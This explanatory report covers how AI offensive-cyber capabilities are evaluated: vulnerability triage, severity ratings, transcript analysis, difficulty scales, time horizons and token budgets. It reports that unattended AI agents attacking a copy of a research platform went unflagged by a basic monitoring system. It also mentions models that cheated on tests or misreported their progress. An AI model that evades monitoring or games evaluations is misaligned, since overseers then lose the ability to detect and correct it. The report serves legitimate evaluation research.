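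AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows how much work triage can be. It describes the exercise in which a model found a five-step attack on AISI's research platform. The search lasted two weeks and took place on a copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data. The models played an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data, steal login secrets or gain more privileges. The team tried three methods:

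- A model read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- A model worked as an unattended agent and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each of its actions, and followed up the best leads by hand.

Reading the source code produced the most reports that the models labelled "high" or "critical", but it was also the least reliable method. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that an attacker couldn't use them in practice. Some were compromises that AISI had made deliberately. In other cases, the model hadn't checked for a protection elsewhere in the code that already dealt with the problem. Only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports, so this method took the most human time, even though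 it was the easiest to set up.

For example, suppose a model produces 200 reports, of which 20 are correct, and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 400 hours and costs £20,000 at £50 an hour. By comparison, AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for its entire exercise. If a second model first discards 80% of the false reports and keeps 90% of the correct ones, the engineer has 54 left to check, which takes 108 hours, but the filter has also discarded two real vulnerabilities. AISI used a second model as a filter in some cases, and its engineers still had to check the remaining reports.

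The unattended agent and the researcher-directed model gave more conclusive results. Both found the weakness that made the five-step attack possible, and the agent proved that the attack worked by reaching data it had no permission to read. That leaves much less room for doubt than pointing to a suspicious line of code, because people can disagree about whether the code is dangerous.

A count of the vulnerabilities a model has found means little without the number of rejected reports and the name of whoever checked them. False reports also matter for judging risk, because criminals have to sort through them too. A novice who gets 50 real flaws mixed with 5,000 imaginary ones may not be able to tell them apart. But if the model can also write and test exploits, it can do the sorting for the novice, and the false reports no longer offer much protection.

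### How consistently experts rate severity

Once a specialist has confirmed a flaw, someone has to rate its severity, usually with a CVSS score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. Professionals often disagree about these scores. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated common kinds of vulnerability inconsistently. The inconsistencies were mainly in three parts of the score: the attack vector, whether the victim has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

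Two raters can score the same flaw differently without either making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose a flaw in a program that reads image files gives an attacker complete control. One rater pictures someone opening a malicious photo on a laptop, so she chooses Local for the attack vector and says that the victim has to act. The formula gives 7.8, which counts as high. Another rater pictures a website that automatically makes thumbnails of uploaded photos, so he chooses Network and says that nobody has to act. He gets 9.8, which counts as critical.

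People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated several vulnerabilities, so the share of ratings that changed could be much lower. For example, if each person rated four and had an independent 25% chance of changing each rating, about 68% would change at least one. Even a 25% chance would be high for a measure that companies use to decide what to fix first.

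Security experience doesn't seem to be enough to make raters agree on CVSS scores. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the CVSS categories than with the raters' experience or their knowledge of the documentation, which 30% had never read. In one earlier study they describe, which used an older version of CVSS, 38% of ratings fell into a different severity level from the US government's database. In another, security experts and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied widely.

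Evaluators should therefore be wary of a claim that a model found "ten critical vulnerabilities". It would be more informative to say what an attacker needs before using each flaw and what they can do afterwards, and to have two people rate each flaw independently. The experts' judgement still has value. Whether a working attack is high or critical is partly a matter of convention, but AISI's engineers rejected many of the models' reports because the attack wouldn't work in practice, which someone can test.

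### What the experts didn't foresee

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but at least one did before the year ended. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt.

The forecast may have been better than it looks. AISI's staff presumably based it on the network they meant to build, and the router error made the real one easier. They also had to judge both how hard the network was and how fast AI was improving, and a career in security prepares people well only for the first.

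AISI's failed forecast suggests that evaluators would do better to start building a harder range before they expect to need it. If they wait until models solve the current one, they could spend months unable to measure progress. One failed forecast doesn't establish how good AISI is at forecasting.

In the cloud exercise, AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have caught the five-step attack, even though they had built the platform and knew it well. Each step depended on a different technique, so someone checking the steps one at a time might not have seen how they combined into an attack.

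The case shows that a model can find something that normal checks by competent people overlook, at a price low enough to repeat the search every week. It doesn't show that the model was better than a specialist. A fair test of that would compare the model with an expert who spent days searching for a way in, and AISI didn't run one.

The exercise also tested whether AISI's monitoring would detect the agents. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the unattended agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. Two products on one platform are a small sample, but the difference suggests that a company with monitoring can still miss an AI intruder.

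### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the record of everything an agent wrote, every command it ran and every reply it got. It's usually the best evidence of why a run succeeded or failed, but one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. A transcript of 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words, would take 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. AISI reports that the exercise that led to its July incidents had 122 runs. If each transcript had been that long, one specialist would have needed about a year of full-time work to read them all.

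Evaluators who report only the pass rate, without reading the transcripts, can miss important problems. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that two models with similar pass rates may behave very differently, for example if one is more likely to do damage along the way or to misreport its progress. Agent tests also depend on a lot of software, and a bug in any of it can change the score. A model might fail because a program it needs is missing, not because it lacks hacking skill. Docent, an AI tool from the research organisation Transluce, found such missing packages in one test environment.

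Several groups have built tools that use AI to help read transcripts. AISI has open-sourced two of them. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from AISI, describes how Inspect Scout helps turn transcripts into structured data. Transect, which AISI introduced in October 2026, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretations against the original text. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using similar tools to find measurement problems, including cases where a model cheated.

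These tools change the specialist's work but don't replace the specialist. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, says that transcripts are too long for experts to review consistently. The speaker proposes a system that scans them automatically and assembles evidence for an expert to review. Before the scanning starts, experts define what the evaluation is supposed to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. In Zero Energy, a scanner set to look for traffic that shouldn't have passed the router could have flagged the error in seconds, but someone would first have had to know to look for that traffic.

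#### How often AI graders are wrong

An AI grader's accuracy depends on the task, the instructions and the model. A grader may be excellent at noticing that a program is missing but poor at recognising an unfamiliar attack. Evaluators can't assume that a grader's accuracy on one test will carry over to another, so they need a way to assess its reliability. AISI has developed a statistical framework for doing this.

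Even an accurate scanner leaves a specialist with a good deal of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault in the test. A scanner that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound transcripts would flag 67, of which 18 are faulty. A specialist can read 67 transcripts much sooner than 1,000, but would still miss two faults. Reading 50 of the 933 transcripts that the scanner passed would give the specialist only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them.

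Planting known faults is a more efficient check. A specialist could take 40 sound transcripts, insert a different realistic fault into each, and count how many the scanner catches. This tests the scanner only on the kinds of fault the specialist thought to insert, so both could still miss an unfamiliar kind.

An AI grader can also affect the main result. In ExploitGym, an AI judge decided which of Mythos Preview's 226 retrieved secrets counted toward its score of 157. If 10% of those verdicts were wrong, about 23 tasks would be misjudged. The errors might partly cancel out, but if they all went in the same direction, the score could be off by about 23.

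Evaluators can avoid some of this uncertainty by having an ordinary program check for a precise effect, as ExploitBench does. A specialist has to design the check only once, and it then works for every model. Whether an attacker would have been caught, or whether a step required real insight, is much harder to check this way. For those questions, it makes sense to have an AI tool find the relevant passages and a specialist read them.

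## How the difficulty of a task is measured

Even when a specialist confirms that a model solved a task, the result means little unless readers know how hard the task was. Evaluators measure difficulty by an expert's rating, the time people need to solve the task, or the share of models that succeed, and these measures can give different results.

A task's difficulty can be measured by an expert's rating, the time people need to solve it, or the share of models that solve it, and these measures can give different results. For example, the task might be to find one simple mistake in a 50,000-line program. An expert who has seen the mistake might call the task easy, because anyone who looked at the right line would spot it. People who haven't seen it might need eight hours, nearly all of it spent reading. Half of the models tested might solve it. If an evaluator reports only that a model solved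 "a hard task", readers can't tell which measure "hard" refers to.

The share of models that solve a task is the easiest measure of its difficulty to obtain, because evaluators have to run the models anyway. Item response theory, a more refined version that comes from the design of school exams, uses data on which models solved which tasks to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. This is useful for comparing models with one another, but it doesn't relate their ability to human ability, and it can't rank tasks that no model has solved.

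Measuring difficulty by how poorly models score can be circular. Turing, a company that sells test tasks, advertises a set on which leading models score no more than 25%, and says it hardens or discards tasks that become too easy. Because the company selects tasks this way, low scores on the set are not evidence that the models are weak.

### Irregular's rating system

Labels like "medium" depend on who assigns them. To make ratings from different sources comparable, Irregular developed SOLVE, which replaces the single label with a set of questions about the challenge and its solution. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 10:

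- Code analysis: how much code there is, and how hard it is to read and understand.
- Vulnerability discovery: how complicated the flaw is, and whether it sits in one function or arises from several programs interacting.
- Exploit development: how hard it is to write a working exploit once the flaw is known.
- Expert knowledge: how much the solver must know about a special field, such as cryptography.

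The overall score stays close to the highest of the four, because one very hard part makes the whole challenge very hard. Irregular suggests that a newcomer to security research can usually solve challenges below 4, an experienced researcher those below 7, and an expert those below 9. The score applies to a particular set-up, so giving the solver a hint or switching off a defence can lower it.

Irregular compared SOLVE scores with the results of DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Across 16 challenges, the scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on a logarithmic scale). Each competition measure accounted for only 88% of the variation in the other, so SOLVE came fairly close to the best result that could be expected.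 However, the sample was small, and Irregular chose which challenges to include.

A rater has to know the flaw to use SOLVE, so it can't score the difficulty of finding a zero-day that hasn't been discovered yet. This limits its use for testing the strongest models.

#### Scoring a whole attack

SOLVE covers only finding and exploiting flaws in code. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends it to whole attacks by adding reconnaissance, operational security, social engineering and planning. Raters divide an attack into steps and score each step on every skill except planning, which gets one score for the whole attack. They use written descriptions of what the scores mean. For the breadth of reconnaissance, for example, 0 means the challenge supplies the target's exact address, and 10 means the target actively tries to stop anyone from finding out about it.

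If a step requires two skills with scores a and b, its score is ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1). The harder skill has more influence on the result. For example, scores of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7. The rater combines the step scores with the same kind of formula, then adds a fifth of the planning score.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack that MITRE based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A victim opens a disguised file, and the attackers quickly take whatever documents they can reach. They then decide the victim is worth more effort, install malware that is harder to detect, steal passwords and use them to enter a second computer.

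The hardest step, moving to the second computer, scores 3.4. Collecting and removing data from the first computer scores 3.0, while a later round of collection scores 0.8. The planning score of 4.2 accounts for 0.84 of the total of 5.4, so the ten steps together must account for about 4.6. Each step on its own is in the range a newcomer can usually manage, but the whole attack is in the range for an experienced researcher.

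That agrees with the earlier calculation for long attacks, in which many easy steps add up to a hard task. The exact weights are less certain. By this formula, ten steps scored 3.0 are about as hard as one step scored 5.3, before planning is added. The DownUnderCTF comparison can't confirm this because it didn't include whole attacks. Irregular calls the weight it gives to planning its current best estimate. Irregular also recommends reporting the scores of individual steps, which is sensible because two attacks with the same total can require very different skills.

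### Human time as a scale

Time is easier to explain than a difficulty rating, because most people have some idea of what an expert can do in eight hours but few know what a SOLVE score of 6 means. However, evaluators get human completion times from competitions, estimates and experiments, and each source has its own bias.

#### First-solve times

Competitions record how long the first team took to solve each challenge. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Cybench uses these first-solve times to measure difficulty, and they range from 2 minutes to about 25 hours. They require no extra work to collect, but they describe the fastest team, which may be much faster than a typical expert.

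If difficulty is measured by the fastest team's time, a challenge will also tend to look easier when more teams enter. Suppose the median team needs four hours, and about two-thirds of teams take between two and eight hours. If solving times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 100 teams would typically need about 42 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 about 25.

Solve times can also overstate a challenge's difficulty. A team may leave a challenge until the second day because it is worth few points, or spend hours waiting for a program to finish.

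#### Estimates

Experts can estimate how long a task would take without anyone attempting it. This is often the only affordable method for long tasks. Having three experts attempt each of 30 eight-hour tasks would take 720 hours of skilled work, even if they all finished on schedule.

The longest tasks tend to have the weakest evidence for their difficulty. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026), which mainly tests software skills, has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

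Reference times can also bias estimates of task length. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used Cybench's first-solve times as a reference for many of its estimates. A reader objected that those times describe the fastest team, and Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his results for AI were so much lower than METR's.

#### Measured times

Timing people directly is the best method, but evaluators still have to decide whose times to count. METR uses only successful attempts. If one expert finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight and a third gives up after twenty, METR rates the task at four hours, the geometric mean of two and eight. Because this leaves out the third expert's failure, a task that many experts can't do at all may look fairly short.

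The measured difficulty also depends on who attempts the tasks. A recruitment notice for a later study, Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, promised professionals tasks matched to their skills. This is a reasonable way to use experts whose time is expensive, but it measures how long a suitable specialist needs for each task, and no single person could achieve those times across the whole test.

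### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to turn human times into a single figure for each model, called its time horizon. The evaluator runs the model on tasks of many different lengths, marks each result as a success or a failure, and fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

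Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. Fitting finds the values of h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, b, determines how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles.

Suppose the fit gives a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

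| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

For the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the left-hand side is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 120 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. Someone could therefore correctly describe this model as able to do two-hour tasks or 24-minute tasks, depending on which horizon they used. With a slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes.

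According to METR (2026), a model's time horizon refers to the amount of human labour it can replace, though it is often misread as the length of time the model can work by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, for example, but that isn't a time horizon because it measures the model's time rather than a person's.

A careful estimate of what a model can do needs several conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite.

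### How fast cyber time horizons have grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which it described as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The later estimate implies that the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold under the earlier one.

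The newer estimate is between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks over a similar period.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends predicted. At the February rate, the 80% horizon would take almost two years, or nearly five doublings, to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. There are only six such tasks, so this doesn't establish its horizon. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

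#### Why the horizon is now hard to measure

Evaluators need tasks that a model fails in order to locate its time horizon. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, but the best models succeed on the longest tasks almost every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

Suppose six tasks each take an expert 12 hours, and the slope is again 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours would have a 41% chance of solving all six on one attempt each, and a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours would have an 88% chance. If an evaluator sees six successes, either horizon is plausible, although one is ten times the other.

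Longer tasks would make the estimates more precise, as METR found with software. When it increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though the interval is still wide.

The statistical method can also affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a 20% drop equals about six weeks of progress, so the error is a much smaller problem than the shortage of long tasks.

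### Independent estimates

A few other researchers have estimated cyber time horizons using different tasks and human times. In June 2025, Peters estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters (2025) later listed the study's weaknesses, including that each model had only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks were competition puzzles.

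Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, found that AI agents had a 50% horizon of about one hour, which is about ten times higher. They entered the agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 competition with more than 8,000 human teams. The organisers' records showed how long people took from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. These times include any breaks, so they probably overstate the work involved.

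Petrov and Volkov describe this as an hour of a median participant's effort, but they label the accompanying chart as using the top 1% of teams. When they recalculated the horizon with different definitions of an expert team, the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude, so the distinction matters less than it might seem.

The 2026 study that Lyptus Research recruited for used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with two million tokens per task. A larger token budget gave a much longer horizon.

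| Study | Source of human times | Horizon of the best models tested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | First-solve times and AI-assisted estimates | 6 minutes (50%) | About 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 competition | Recorded during the competition | About 1 hour (50%) | – |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten professionals | About 3 hours (50%) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
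| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | – | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do, partly because scaling all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every task takes people three times as long as the evaluator thinks, all the horizons should be three times longer, but they still double at the same rate.

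An error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose the horizon rose from 10 to 80 minutes in 15 months, which is three doublings, or one every five months. If the evaluator had the 10-minute tasks right but estimated that the 80-minute tasks took 160 minutes, the horizon would appear to have doubled four times, or once every 3.75 months. This could happen because long tasks have the fewest measured times.

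The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. Petrov and Volkov give no doubling time, and Peters says that the grants that funded his research led to the formation of Lyptus, whose study extended his own. Still, all three estimates are far shorter than a year, and the Lyptus study included professionals from outside AISI. It is reasonable to conclude that the horizon was doubling about every five or six months before Mythos Preview. The horizon's current length is much less certain.

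### Whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty

Ratings and human times are useful for judging a model only if tasks that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too, which is broadly the case. METR found that its curve fitted the results fairly well, although success rates jumped at around one minute, where one collection of tasks ended and another began. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily from the trivial challenges to the hard ones.

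But the relationship varies greatly with the type of task. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI agent called CAI with human experts on 54 CTF challenges. CAI was 774 times faster at reverse engineering and 938 times faster at forensics (reconstructing what happened on a computer from traces). The humans were faster at binary exploitation and cryptography.

The total human times for reverse engineering and forensics were nearly five days each and may include time when nobody was working, so the largest ratios are probably exaggerated. The results for categories in which people were faster are more convincing, because breaks would have made people look slower there too. The details are out of date, since GPT-6 Astra now gets a perfect score on Irregular's short exploitation tasks. But two tasks that take people the same time could still differ greatly in difficulty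 for a model, so a model's time horizon depends partly on the mix of tasks in the test.

#### The FrontierCyber results

FrontierCyber is a harder case, because its targets are real products in which nobody planted a flaw. Without a known solution to rate, Irregular has to predict the difficulty of each challenge from the properties of the target. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that these include the programming language, how closely people have already examined the product, how often they have found flaws in it, and how strong its defences are. Irregular reports these success rates:

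| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the difficulty labels had been perfect predictors, success rates would have fallen with each step up in difficulty. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard, so the labels below Elite predicted almost nothing about its success.

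Astra's reversal could be chance. Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges at each level, but even with 100 Medium and 100 Hard ones, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 9. Sol's results also rise slightly from Medium to Hard, but that is weak confirmation because both models faced the same challenges, so a few mislabelled ones could have affected both.

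The Elite result is also not decisive. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply at least about 190 challenges below Elite, leaving at most about 30 Elite ones. Failing all 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

The disorder in the middle has several other plausible explanations. One is that a target is only as hard to break into as its easiest way in, which the rater can't see. A rater would predict high difficulty for a database that specialists have examined for years, but if the specialists had all overlooked one simple flaw, the challenge would be easy for whoever noticed it.

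People and AI models may also have different weaknesses. Irregular's predictions account for how readable the code is. Unreadable code slows people down a great deal, but it may be a smaller obstacle for a model that can read thousands of lines in minutes. Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for people and models.

Ratings for phones and other devices could contain further errors, because Irregular rates the most similar piece of software and multiplies the result by factors for the device, the objective and how the attacker gets in. If one of those factors is wrong, a whole group of challenges will be rated at the wrong level. Difficulty can also change after Irregular makes its prediction, because someone may publish a flaw or a manufacturer may fix one.

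A specialist could help decide between these explanations by using SOLVE to rate the flaws that Astra used. If most of the Hard challenges that Astra solved had solutions rated 3, the difficulty predictions were too high, and "39% of Hard challenges" greatly overstates its skill. If the solutions were rated 8, Astra did expert work, and its failure on so many Medium challenges would need explaining.

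Irregular reviews solutions after each run and uses them to adjust its difficulty ratings. This should improve the ratings, as long as the reviewers judge the solution itself and not just whether a model found it. If they moved a challenge up a level only because models had failed on it, success rates would fall steadily from Easy to Elite in the next results even if the ratings had not improved.

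## How much effort a test lets the model spend

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model's 80% time horizon on the same cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Any score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and a reader who doesn't know the token limit can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

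Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do on a task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators usually want to find the most a model can do, but to learn what ordinary users get from it, they should give it the tools and budget that those users have.

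### What the evaluator controls

| Setting | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Clear instructions and advice to plan raise it. A prompt written for a different model can lower it. |
| Tools | A command line or a code interpreter raises it. One missing program can reduce it to zero. |
| Scaffold | Better planning and recovery from errors raise it. |
| Reasoning effort | More thinking before each action generally raises it, at a higher cost. |
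| Token or turn limit | A higher limit raises it until the model stops making progress. |
| Feedback | Telling the model that an answer is wrong and letting it try again often raises it. |
| Number of attempts | Extra attempts raise it if one success is enough, but not if the evaluator averages them. |
| Hosting | A compressed copy of the model, or a mistake in setting it up, can lower it. |

These settings affect one another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested some models that could take in only 200,000 tokens at once. A long run would normally have to stop when its history reached that size, even with most of its budget left, so the researchers had each model replace its earlier work with a summary and continue.

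Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose an agent fails the bakery challenge, so the evaluator adds a hint to the prompt to try changing the numbers in web addresses. The agent then finds the recipe, but the evaluator has given away the solution, and the result doesn't show whether the agent could solve the next challenge. The usual protection is to improve the prompt and scaffold on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers skipping this step one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark as small as Cybench, which has 40 tasks, that would leave only about ten for the score, so it makes sense to tune on a different benchmark if a similar one exists.

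Some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. METR (2024) called these "spurious" and advised evaluators to patch them or rerun the task, even during the final test. It advised fixing real weaknesses only while working on the development tasks, and not correcting any that remained in the final test. A crashed virtual machine is clearly a spurious failure, but an agent that gives up after an hour is harder to classify, because an attacker might prevent this with one sentence in the prompt.

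### What larger token budgets achieve

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models, found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement, only the money for the tokens.

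Extra tokens were still a poor substitute for a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 9.8 steps to about 16 on The Last Ones, a little under two steps for each doubling of tokens. At that rate, it would need tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps, while Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished with 100 million.

AISI and Irregular then ran some of their private tasks with much larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had limited Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 commands. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger limit mostly led to more failed commands. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual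 limit. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. But they counted a model as improving if its score was rising by as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the models may have had little left to gain. On The Last Ones, two of five models leveled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

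Extra tokens probably help with hacking because the agent can see when an exploit fails and try something else. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that gives the agent no such feedback, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget.

#### The effect on time horizons

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine the time horizon. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert only 12 hours.

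The token limit also changes how fast progress appears to be. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. AISI's February estimate, also based on 2.5 million tokens, was much slower, at 4.7 months. That estimate went back to late 2024, while the new figures cover only models released over the past year, so the difference between the two 2.5 million token estimates reflects recent models more than the token limit.

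AISI still reports results at the low limit because this keeps the results for different models comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A fixed limit is fine for comparing what models can do with little effort, but it gives a poor estimate of the most they can do.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A test could use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded. But if the task can't be completed in 2 million tokens, all 25 will fail. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

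McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total cost, using five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On average, the ten short attempts did better on all five, by 28 percentage points on medical questions but only 3 each on mathematics and software repair. Newer models benefited less from the short attempts. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line and is probably the closest of the five to hacking, Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

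Letting a model submit more than one answer within an attempt also raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. This is realistic for many attacks, since an intruder who enters a wrong password finds out immediately.

### What an attacker could afford

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's cost up to $20 for most hard challenges and close to $100 for a few. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. (The cheapest run was no bargain for an attacker, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than the older Sonnet 4.5.)

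These are small sums for a criminal group. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay for about 40 minutes of a security expert's time at the $500,000 a year (about $250 an hour) that Google DeepMind assumed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that ransomware victims pay attackers an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

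An evaluator has to spread its money much more thinly than an attacker does. Running 70 tasks five times each, at $10 an attempt, costs $3,500 for a single model, and an attacker could spend that whole amount on one valuable target. An expensive test can therefore still spend less on each task than a real attacker would.

Token prices don't reflect all the difficulties and risks of an attack. The attacker needs a model that will cooperate, which means getting past a developer's safeguards or running an open-weight model, and needs somewhere to run the attack from. The attacker also faces serious consequences if caught.

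To find a sensible budget, Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three limits, and every attempt spends its full budget:

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 |
| $10 | 20 | $50 |
| $40 | 25 | $160 |

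A criminal who wants as many victims as possible for the money would choose $10. A spy who wants one particular company's designs, and may get only one try, would pay $40 for the slightly better chance. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks fell and then rose again as the spending limit rose.

### Scaffolds and outside effort

An evaluator who runs a model with a poor scaffold can badly underestimate what the model can do. Petrov and Volkov give two examples from 2024. Meta originally reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows in its CyberSecEval 2 test, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with fairly simple changes to the agent. GPT-4o had scored up to 40% on InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles from a high-school competition, before another team raised its score to 92% after five weeks of work.

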